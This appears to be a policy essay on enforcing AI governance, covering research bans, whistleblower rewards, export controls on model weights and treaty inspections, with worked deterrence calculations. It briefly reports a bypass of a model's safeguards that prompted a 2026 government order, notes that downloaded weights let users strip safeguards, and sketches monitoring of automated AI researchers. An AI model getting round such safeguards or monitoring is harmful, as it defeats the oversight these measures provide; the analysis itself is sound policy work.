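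Juries may also refuse to convict a graduate student if a conviction means 20 years in prison. If juries acquit 10% of guilty defendants and convict 1% of innocent ones, the expected sanction keeps 89% of its force. If people care less about distant years, a 20-year sentence might feel only twice as bad as a five-year one. The longer sentence would then deter no more than the shorter one if it raised the acquittal rate for guilty defendants from 10% to about 55%.

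A ban would also deter lawful research. A better way to train medical-imaging models might also work for general-purpose AI, and the researcher who invents it might not know whether a court would consider the work illegal. If the project is worth $150,000 to the researcher, and a wrongful conviction would feel as bad as losing $20 million, a 1% chance of conviction amounts to an expected loss of $200,000, which is enough to make them abandon the project.

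Severe penalties can also discourage people from reporting accidental discoveries. The draft would set up secure channels for such reports, but a researcher might fear that officials would not believe the discovery was accidental. If the risk of a ten-year sentence is 5% for reporting and 2% for staying silent, the expected sentence is six months for reporting and about ten weeks for silence. Doubling the sentence doubles both figures and makes silence more attractive. Only reliable immunity or a much higher chance of detection would change the researcher's choice.

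### When most of the accused are innocent

Even an accurate test can accuse more innocent people than guilty ones when violations are rare. If 1% of 30,000 monitored researchers break the ban, there are 300 violators and 29,700 innocent researchers. If inspectors detect half of the violators and wrongly accuse 1% of the innocent, they accuse 150 violators and 297 innocent researchers, so about two-thirds of the accused are innocent.

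A second check can correct most of these errors, but it also lets some violators go. The table compares several ways of adding one.

| Procedure | Violators found | Innocent people accused | Share of findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 150 | 297 | 34% |
| Two independent checks of the same quality, both required | 75 | 3 | 96% |
| An independent second check that catches 90% of violators and wrongly confirms 5% of innocent people | 135 | 15 | 90% |
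| A second check that catches 50% of violators but repeats half of the first check's false accusations | 75 | 149 | 34% |
| Two independent checks of the same quality, either sufficient | 225 | 591 | 28% |

The first check could be an automated code review, and the second a human examination of the researcher's experiments. The second check can be thorough because only 447 people need it. It must rely on different evidence from the first, because if both checks wrongly flag the same kind of lawful work, the second halves the number of violators caught without making accusations more reliable.

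The problem gets worse if the ban works. If only 0.1% of researchers are violators, a single check catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 300 innocent people, so only 5% of those flagged are violators. If the check is repeated every year with an independent 1% risk of error, an innocent researcher has almost a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in ten years. That might be tolerable if being flagged led only to an interview, but not if it led to dismissal or arrest.

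### Paying people to talk

Whistleblowers can reveal a project that leaves no visible sign. Scher takes as a model the rewards of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects, but only in cases with sanctions above $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year, an average of about $1.3 million each.

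SEC whistleblower awards vary widely from year to year. They were $255 million in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that they more than doubled after fiscal 2025. These payments show that people come forward, but they don't measure how much fraud the programme deters.

Rewards also attract poor information. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. Excluding those, it received roughly 300 tips for each person it paid, although many awards were probably for tips from earlier years. Enforcing a research ban would require staff to sort honest reports from malicious or mistaken ones before anyone was accused.

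A percentage of the fine is a poor reward for whistleblowers when the main penalty is prison. If a court collects $200,000 from a convicted researcher, a 30% share is $60,000, which may not compensate the colleague who reported them for losing a career. Whistleblowers may also get nothing. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower substantially advanced an SEC investigation but received no payment because the agency had not collected any money.

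Fixed rewards from public funds would work better. If any of 50 people in a secret project could claim $5 million, the organiser would have to pay them more than $250 million in total to outbid the reward. The state would have to pay only one reward to expose the project. Participants would have to be eligible, since almost no one else would know about the project. The SEC pays some people who were involved in misconduct, but reduces their awards.

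Governments can keep people quiet by threatening them or their families. The draft treaty therefore offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting.

### Earlier limits on knowledge

Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous knowledge secret without a law requiring it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld results before and during the Second World War that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Secrecy helped because few people knew this and German scientists got the measurement wrong. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

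American law later made secrecy automatic for information about nuclear weapons. Under the "born secret" doctrine of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government persuaded a district court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published a letter on the subject, and the government dropped the case. The order against *The Progressive* was useless once another publisher had printed the information.

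The Supreme Court never ruled on the doctrine, so the case is a weak precedent for a ban on AI research. To block publication in advance, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher think this would be hard to prove for AI without firm evidence of catastrophic harm. They expect American free-speech law to protect algorithms, but probably not model weights. Punishing someone after publication is also difficult because a public trial can reveal more secrets, so officials often deal with leaks privately.

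Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no private group has been widely reported to have one. Secrecy may have helped limit their spread, but building a bomb also requires materials and large facilities that governments can control. AI research has no comparable physical barrier while experiments remain small.

Invention secrecy orders avoid the detection problem because inventors bring their work to the government. Under a 1951 law, American agencies can order patent applicants not to publish or use an invention that affects national security. Scher and colleagues report that agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography alone. But an AI company can keep a new method secret instead of applying for a patent, so such orders would miss most of the important research.

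In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on guidelines that ruled out a few especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, but let most other work continue. AI researchers would have to give up far more under a ban, because it would stop the work on which many of their careers and companies depend.

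The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity in March 2026, notes that it ran for years at many sites despite an international ban, because the treaty had no effective way to verify compliance.

Publication is probably the easiest part of AI research to restrict. A paper helps strangers only if they can find it, and inspectors can look in the same places. In the *Agreements Have a Clock* model, a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from others. If that share is roughly right, a publication ban could slow followers considerably even if it never detected unpublished research. It would have much less effect on a leader that made its own discoveries.

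### When AI systems do the research

A ban that relies on watching researchers will become less effective as AI systems take over their work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. A report by the think tank IFP found evidence for their claim that AI research is progressing rapidly towards full automation.

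An AI researcher can be copied in seconds, while a human one takes years to train. Suppose one H100 could run five AI researchers, each as productive as a person. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which would look much like a hospital from above, could then run 5,000 of them, as many as the technical staff of all the leading AI companies combined. Fewer people would also know about the site. If each person has the 2% yearly chance of reporting it used earlier, replacing 200 human staff with five people and their AI systems would cut the chance that somebody reports it in a given year from 98% to 10%.

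But AI systems that do research need chips even when they aren't running experiments, so part of the research ban becomes a limit on how compute is used. Inspectors at declared data centres could monitor requests to AI systems for forbidden research, or allow the chips to run only approved models. Scher points out that this works only if inspectors cover almost every relevant cluster, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Chips that governments failed to find when the treaty began would therefore become more dangerous over time.

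Automating AI research would make some enforcement easier. Inspectors can read every word an automated researcher produces without invading a person's privacy, and Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to this than to monitoring people. Automated researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for their experiments. In the example above, a hidden site that used half of its 1,000 chips for experiments could run only 2,500 researchers.

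Governments could also try to stop anyone from building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of research ability. Such rules would have been more useful a few years ago, because AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Also, no test can reliably establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

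### The price of the ban

Effective enforcement would require governments to monitor people who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers, auditors in selected organisations and checks on where former AI researchers work. A web version of the draft's *Article IX* would also provide for monitoring their whereabouts. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

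Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research much more frightening than the monitoring needed for compute. He is fairly optimistic that a committed government could deter most forbidden research within its borders, but doubts that rival states could verify each other's compliance. He thinks limits on compute alone could still work for at least a few years.

If he is right, the research ban would add little protection during those years but would burden researchers from the start. Delaying the ban would still be risky, because a method discovered in the first year would remain available afterwards. A reasonable compromise might be to restrict publication and monitor the largest developers from the beginning, but leave individual researchers alone unless there was specific evidence against them. This would miss some discoveries but avoid most of the surveillance and false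 accusations.

Delay also does harm if it postpones large benefits from safe AI, such as cures for diseases. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that other threats to humanity's survival add a risk of 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks each year of delay could easily do this for several years, but perhaps not for decades. For a research ban, the relevant figure is how much it would reduce risk beyond what a compute cap would achieve alone, which nobody has estimated.

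The ban would also give a few officials great power over science. The draft treaty's governing council would begin with only the United States and China, and the treaty's technical body could change the definition of forbidden research. Eventually someone would have to decide when more advanced AI was safe enough to build. Carlsmith points out that international reviewers might need to see a country's most valuable methods to make that decision, and that if those methods leaked, rivals could use them in secret projects.

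The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, takes almost the opposite approach to secrecy. Its Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Agreements Have a Clock* describes the plan as confining training to audited data centres and making research transparent. Openness would make declared research easier to check and reduce the power that comes from exclusive access to it. It would also give any hidden project the latest methods, so Plan A would depend even more than a research ban would on finding undeclared chips.

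## Export controls on model weights and software

Researchers can share a training method in conversation, but a trained model's weights spread only if somebody copies the file. Producing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, while copying it costs almost nothing. A developer cannot take back weights it has published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that people who download a model can also bypass its built-in safeguards.

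### Why punishment comes too late

Suppose an illegal data centre does $10 million of harm a month. If inspectors shut it down after three months, the total harm is $30 million. If leaked weights do the same monthly harm and stay useful for three years, the total is $360 million, even if the police arrest the leaker the next day. The threat of punishment may still deter a leak, but punishing the leaker afterwards does not limit the damage.

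The leaker may also be an employee who could never pay for the harm. American civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, but a file given away has no transaction value, so the maximum is probably the fixed amount of about $374,000. Prison is a stronger deterrent, except for a thief who works for a foreign government and never enters the United States.

Enforcement therefore has to target whoever holds the weights before the weights leak. If better security costs $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 2% to 1%, it is worth buying when a theft would cause more than $500 million in harm. Developers have their own reasons to protect valuable weights, but they will probably spend too little. If a theft would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $800 million, the extra security is worth $10 million a year to society but only $2 million to the developer.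 The developer won't spend $5 million on it unless a rule requires it to.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control the export of software anyone can copy. Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996, American law put strong encryption on the same list as tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials readily allowed exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, while Americans could buy products with 128-bit keys at home.

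In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, and copies soon spread to other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world were using the program, and convicting him would not have removed their copies.

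Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained publication. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the appeals court left no binding ruling.

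The United States relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the company promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and allowed the export of published source code after notice to the government.

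By that time foreign supply had undermined much of the case for controls. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The weak encryption that American firms could export had also become unsafe. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

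The controls did affect large companies. Netscape and Microsoft sold versions of their browsers with weaker encryption abroad for years. Determined users could get strong encryption almost from the start, but most people used whatever came with their software, so the rules probably delayed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary foreign customers.

### What carries over to model weights

Model weights are as easy to copy as Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, and foreign supply weakens export controls on them as it did for encryption. Chinese developers publish advanced models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, and American rules cannot remove those models from computers in other countries.

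Free-speech protection may also extend to model weights, although Bernstein's case concerned code that programmers write and read, and people can't read a trillion weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway, which in American law usually include quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

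Model weights differ from encryption software mainly in the cost of the first copy. One programmer wrote Pretty Good Privacy, but only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a government knows whom to regulate before release. Running a copied model also takes more hardware. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill the memory of 25 80-gigabyte H100s, or seven if the model is compressed to a quarter of its size. Most households can't afford seven H100s, but a small company easily can.

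The American and Chinese governments have since tried three kinds of control, with very different results.

| Control | What it covered | Who could observe compliance | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weights rule, January 2025 | Unpublished weights of the largest models | Mainly the developer | Export fines; up to 20 years in prison | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Access to two models by foreign nationals | The models' users | Export fines; up to 20 years in prison | Both models offline within hours and restored on 1 July |
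| China's draft, October 2026 | Transfer abroad of 23 AI technologies | Anyone, for public releases; the two parties, for private deals | Penalties in existing trade law | Registration in force while the list is a draft |

### The American rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with chips, but it also put model weights on the American export control list. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving out models with public weights.

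The exclusion for published weights reversed the usual logic of marginal deterrence. A developer needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but could publish them worldwide without it. The legal reason was that American export rules generally do not cover published software. The exclusion probably wouldn't have tempted many developers to publish, since few companies would give away a model that cost a billion dollars just to avoid applying for a licence.

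Violations would have been hard to detect, because a two-terabyte file can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes without a customs inspection. However, the rule applied to only a few developers, and auditors could have asked each of them where it stored its weights and who had access. A large company would also have had trouble hiding the fact that it served customers from a foreign data centre.

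The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. The department said that the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The administration promised a replacement, but its form and timing were unclear when the law firm Jenner & Block published *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule failed for political reasons, so it provides no evidence about whether controls on weights can be enforced.

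### The order of 12 June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a letter from the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone the same day. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

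The letter cost very little to enforce. The government needed no inspectors, because many of Anthropic's hundreds of millions of customers would have noticed if the models had stayed online. The letter worked because the weights had never left servers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published them on launch day, the letter would have come too late.

#### Whether the order was justified

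The government acted after a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The Trump adviser David Sacks described the result as a working cyberweapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

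If Anthropic was right, the order took a product away from the company's customers without making attackers much weaker. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the government disclosed no specific threat. But a control on one company's model protects the public only to the extent that attackers cannot use another model. Similarly, limits on American encryption did little to stop foreigners who could buy encryption elsewhere.

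#### Whether access is an export

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this rule applies only when the technology itself is released. Fable's users receive answers but never see the weights. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

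Commerce could argue that access to a model counts as release because rivals can use its answers for distillation, but the essay finds this unconvincing. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it. If the possibility of extracting source code doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

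Rozenshtein suggests that some dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. That could justify blocking instructions for a cyberattack but would not easily justify blocking every answer to every foreigner. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

#### What a secret standard does to incentives

Anthropic complied within hours, although doubts about the law would normally weaken a sanction by giving a company that expects to win in court less reason to obey. A frontier developer needs the government's goodwill on many other matters, so defiance would probably hurt it far more than the fine. Pressure from the administration was enough to make OpenAI limit a release. Two weeks after Anthropic complied, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire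 to Licensing* (2026) reports.

The administration then drew up a framework for such decisions but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already objected that the June order was issued without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold of danger.

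A secret standard weakens a developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose that losing a model for three weeks costs a developer $500 million. If the developer expects a 50% chance of withdrawal with poor safeguards and 30% with good ones, good safeguards are worth $100 million to it. If a published test changes those chances to 80% with poor safeguards and 5% with good ones, good safeguards are worth $375 million. The Commerce Department's power over a known company is strong enough, so better evidence and clearer rules would improve enforcement more than larger penalties.

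### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence for restricted technologies and could not export prohibited ones. The prohibited items include AI systems that generate malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they also include core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

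The draft treats some ways of supplying a model very differently from others. The financial site JRJ printed the ministry's explanation in *Ministry of Commerce Responds on Plans to Add AI to the Export Catalogue* (2026).

| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
| As a small version that runs on the user's device | Not covered |
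| On its own cloud servers abroad | Covered, with an automatic licence available |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Covered |
| By publishing the weights | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| Technology that is already public | Not covered |

Exempting online access from the controls makes sense if the aim is to keep control, because a company can switch off a service it has sold access to, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights. The rule also gives developers a reason to sell access and keep their weights at home, where the government can reach them. Exempting technology that is already public makes sense because controlling it would be futile.

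The draft's treatment of new open releases is harder to defend on safety grounds. Publishing weights is the one form of export that nobody can reverse, yet companies would receive permission almost as soon as they reported a release. The ministry says it wants to support open-source innovation. Chinese developers have also won many foreign users by publishing models, so a strict rule would hurt China. Like the American rule of 2025, the draft controls private transfers more strictly than publication.

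The ministry could still use the automatic licence to learn who is about to publish what. It already gets this information through a temporary registration requirement. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use, and must state the recipient, the purpose and the expected price. Companies decide for themselves whether the requirement applies.

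This is self-reporting, which works best when violators expect the authority to find out anyway. The ministry can compare its register with the models published on the internet at almost no cost, but for a private deal it may have only the seller's word unless the buyer or an employee talks. The announcement sets no new penalties, but China's regulations on technology trade have long allowed fines of up to five times the unlawful gain and prosecution in serious cases.

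Early evidence suggests that well-known companies will comply. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered to publish models and license them overseas. But registration is a small burden and lets them carry on, so it doesn't show whether they would comply if they were refused permission.

### From a few holders to many

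The two American cases and the Chinese draft all depend on only a few companies holding the most capable models. Theft becomes much harder to prevent as that number grows. Suppose each holder independently has a 2% chance each year of losing a copy and spends $5 million a year guarding the weights.

| Holders of the weights | Chance that at least one copy escapes in a year | Yearly risk each may run if the total is to stay at 10% | Yearly cost of security |
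|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 3.5% | $15 million |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | $50 million |
| 100 | 87% | 0.1% | $500 million |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.001% | $50 billion |

Security for 100 holders costs ten times as much as for ten, and a leak is still far more likely. To keep the overall risk at 10%, each holder would need to be about ten times as secure, which would raise the cost further. For enforcement purposes, selling a model to 100 foreign customers to run on their own servers is therefore close to publishing it, even if the contracts forbid copying.

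Distillation spreads a model's abilities without anybody copying the weights. If a rival needs 10 billion tokens of answers and pays $10 per million, the answers cost $100,000, compared with perhaps $1 billion to train the original. The imitation is usually weaker, and the rival still has to pay for its own training. The developer handles every request, so it can look for unusual use and cut off suspects, but it loses a paying customer with each false positive. Such measures can slow distillation, but they can't stop it without closing the service to legitimate users too.

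American officials suggested they might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Part of the industry campaigned against this. A ban could probably stop large American cloud companies from offering those models, because they are easy to inspect and have a lot to lose, but it would be nearly impossible to enforce against people who had already downloaded a model and ran it on their own equipment. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The administration's own framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it is strictest with the companies that kept their weights private.

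Even perfect security only delays rivals, because they can eventually train an equivalent model themselves. At the rates of algorithmic progress considered earlier, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in one year if progress is tenfold a year, or in 2.1 years if it is threefold. With ten holders at the risk assumed in the table, the chance that no copy escapes is 82% over one year and 65% over 2.1 years, so security would probably preserve most of that delay. With 100 holders, the chance that no copy escapes in one year is only 13%.

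A one-year delay could be valuable if defenders used it to repair the software that a new model can attack. A government could try to create this delay by requiring developers to wait before they publish weights. Violations would be easy to detect because the developers are known and publication is public, but the rule would have to bind every developer with a comparable model. If nine of ten developers waited a year and the tenth published after a month, everyone would have the capability after a month.

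## Enforcing a treaty against a state

Courts can fine a company or imprison a smuggler, but no court can enforce a penalty against a government that breaks a treaty, and the government's security services may help hide the violation. Other governments can punish it, but trade sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and an attack on a data centre could start a war. The violator can also leave the agreement. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb three years later and has kept its weapons through two decades of sanctions.

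### How often inspectors have to look

Suppose a state gains g from a violation that nobody discovers and loses F if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance of an inspection that exposes the violation, the state can expect to gain (1 − p)g − pF by cheating. It therefore complies when

p ≥ g / (g + F)

This threshold is lower than the one in the rule for companies, g > pF, because it assumes that inspectors arrive in time to take the gain away. The table sets g at 1 and shows the results when that assumption fails, or when other governments ignore half of what the inspectors find.

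| Loss if caught (F) | Chance of inspection needed | If inspectors come too late to remove the gain | If only half of the findings lead to a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 11% | 20% |

Inspectors can also miss a violation at a site they visit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example about company auditors that also applies here. An auditor who checks 8 of 20 items a year, and spots a fault in an item 80% of the time when they check it, has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault within one year and a 69% chance within three. A large hidden site could break a compute cap in days, so three years is much too long.

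Inspections that deter violations are hard to sustain because they stop finding anything. Suppose catching a violation is worth 50 times the money and diplomatic trouble that an inspection takes. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is at least 2%. If inspections are voluntary, the state ends up violating the treaty about 2% of the time, and a harsher sanction reduces inspections rather than violations. A treaty can avoid this by fixing the number of inspections in advance.

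### Why harsh sanctions can keep states out

A company has to obey the law of the country where it operates, but a state can refuse to sign. Let B be the value of membership, which comes mostly from the restraint of rivals, K the cost of compliance, and a the chance that the others wrongly punish a state that complied. The state joins if

B > K + aF

If B is 2.5, K is 2 and a is 10%, the state joins when F is 1 or 4, because its expected loss from false accusation is 0.1 or 0.4. It stays out when F is 9, because the expected loss is then 0.9.

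The problem is smaller if false accusations can come only from inspections. At F = 9, inspectors need to visit only 10% of the time. If one visit in ten ends in a false accusation, the expected loss is 0.09, compared with 0.05 at F = 1. Intelligence reports can be wrong however rarely inspectors visit. A treaty meant to combine severe sanctions with many members should therefore impose those sanctions only after an inspection.

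A coalition can also make staying out less attractive. Scher and colleagues propose denying chips to non-members, threatening them with sanctions and visa bans, and offering members security and access to AI infrastructure. If these measures made staying out worse by one unit, the state in the example would join even at F = 9. They could work on a country that imports all its chips, but probably not on the United States or China.

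### The arms-control record

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. If there had been 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors had picked among them at random, seven inspections would have covered 10%, enough to deter a test if the loss from exposure was at least nine times the gain from an undetected test. Three inspections would have covered about 4%, and the loss would have had to be about 22 times the gain. Seismologists could not determine how many inspections were enough, because that depended on how much the Soviet Union feared getting caught. The treaty the two sides signed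 later that year left underground tests legal.

Moscow also saw the inspections as an opportunity for espionage. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that the risk of such spying explains why arms control is so rare. A state has to give inspectors enough access to show that it is complying, but what they see may help its rival in a later war. Sometimes one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give. In the joining condition, the lost secrets add to K and may be its largest part.

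The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) nuclear safeguards have worked better than most, because making bomb material takes reactors or enrichment plants. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency approved a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept it. In North Korea, detection worked but the sanction failed. The agency demanded a special inspection in 1993 after intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium, and North Korea refused.

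Biological weapons are much easier to hide. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme in 1992. If outsiders could not prove a violation of that size for more than a decade, they would have little hope of proving that a few dozen researchers had worked on forbidden algorithms. However, Daley notes that negotiations to add inspections failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, not only because of technical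 difficulties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much stronger rule. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the convention's council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever demanded one, although members probably have not all complied, since they have repeatedly accused each other of violations. A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return. The right to inspect adds very little to p if governments are reluctant to use it.

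Large-scale AI training falls somewhere between nuclear and biological weapons in how hard it is to verify compliance. A cluster of thousands of chips is an industrial installation that outsiders can find, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies. Daley warns that an inspector checking a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. The state may restrict access to protect this information, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads its rival to demand more access. Better analysis software can make this worse, because software that can detect a forbidden run in power and network records can also find other secrets in them.

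### What the draft treaty would do

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but make them harder to start. An inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. Each country faces at most 20 of these inspections a year. If intelligence has narrowed the search to 100 suspicious buildings, 20 visits give a 20% chance of reaching any one of them, which is enough to deter cheating if the loss from being caught is four times the gain from going undetected. With 1,000 buildings, the chance is 2%, and the loss would have to be 49 times the gain.

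The timetable is fast for diplomacy. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Once the council orders an inspection, the government has 24 hours to open the site. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the cap before the explanation is due, so inspectors would often find that the model already exists.

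If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Under the draft, these actions are a last resort, must be proportionate and must stop when the threat has gone, and the attacker must publicly explain them. A party may also act on credible evidence before the council does, and the council reviews the action afterwards. In a dispute between the two founding members, acting first may be the only part of the procedure that the accused cannot block.

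The draft also asks parties not to treat such an attack as a provocation or retaliate against it. A small country facing a united coalition might comply, but it is hard to believe that a clause signed years earlier would stop a nuclear power from retaliating if missiles destroyed its data centres.

A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and mention stronger options such as kill switches that would let China and the United States shut down each other's clusters. Such a switch would make leaving much less attractive, but it would also make joining riskier for any government that thought its rival might misuse it.

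### Sanctions short of force

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and treats severe economic sanctions as the baseline. The obvious sanction is to cut off the violator's supply of chips, because so few companies make them. This works slowly, since the violator keeps the chips it has. If everyone else's computing power doubles each year, a country without new chips has half its former relative computing power after one year and a quarter after two. That is a heavy loss over a decade, but it would not stop a training run that takes weeks. Smuggling weakens the sanction further, as American export controls have shown. The sanction also favors the United States, because American companies design most of the leading chips and China has no similar leverage.

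Trade sanctions affect more of the economy and cost more to impose. Suppose they cost the violator $100 billion and the countries imposing them $40 billion. The threat of sanctions is credible only if those countries expect renewed compliance, or deterring other violators, to be worth more than $40 billion. If ten countries split the cost equally, each can save $4 billion by leaving the sanctions to the other nine. An appeal to the United Nations Security Council would not help against China or the United States, because each can veto the Council's resolutions.

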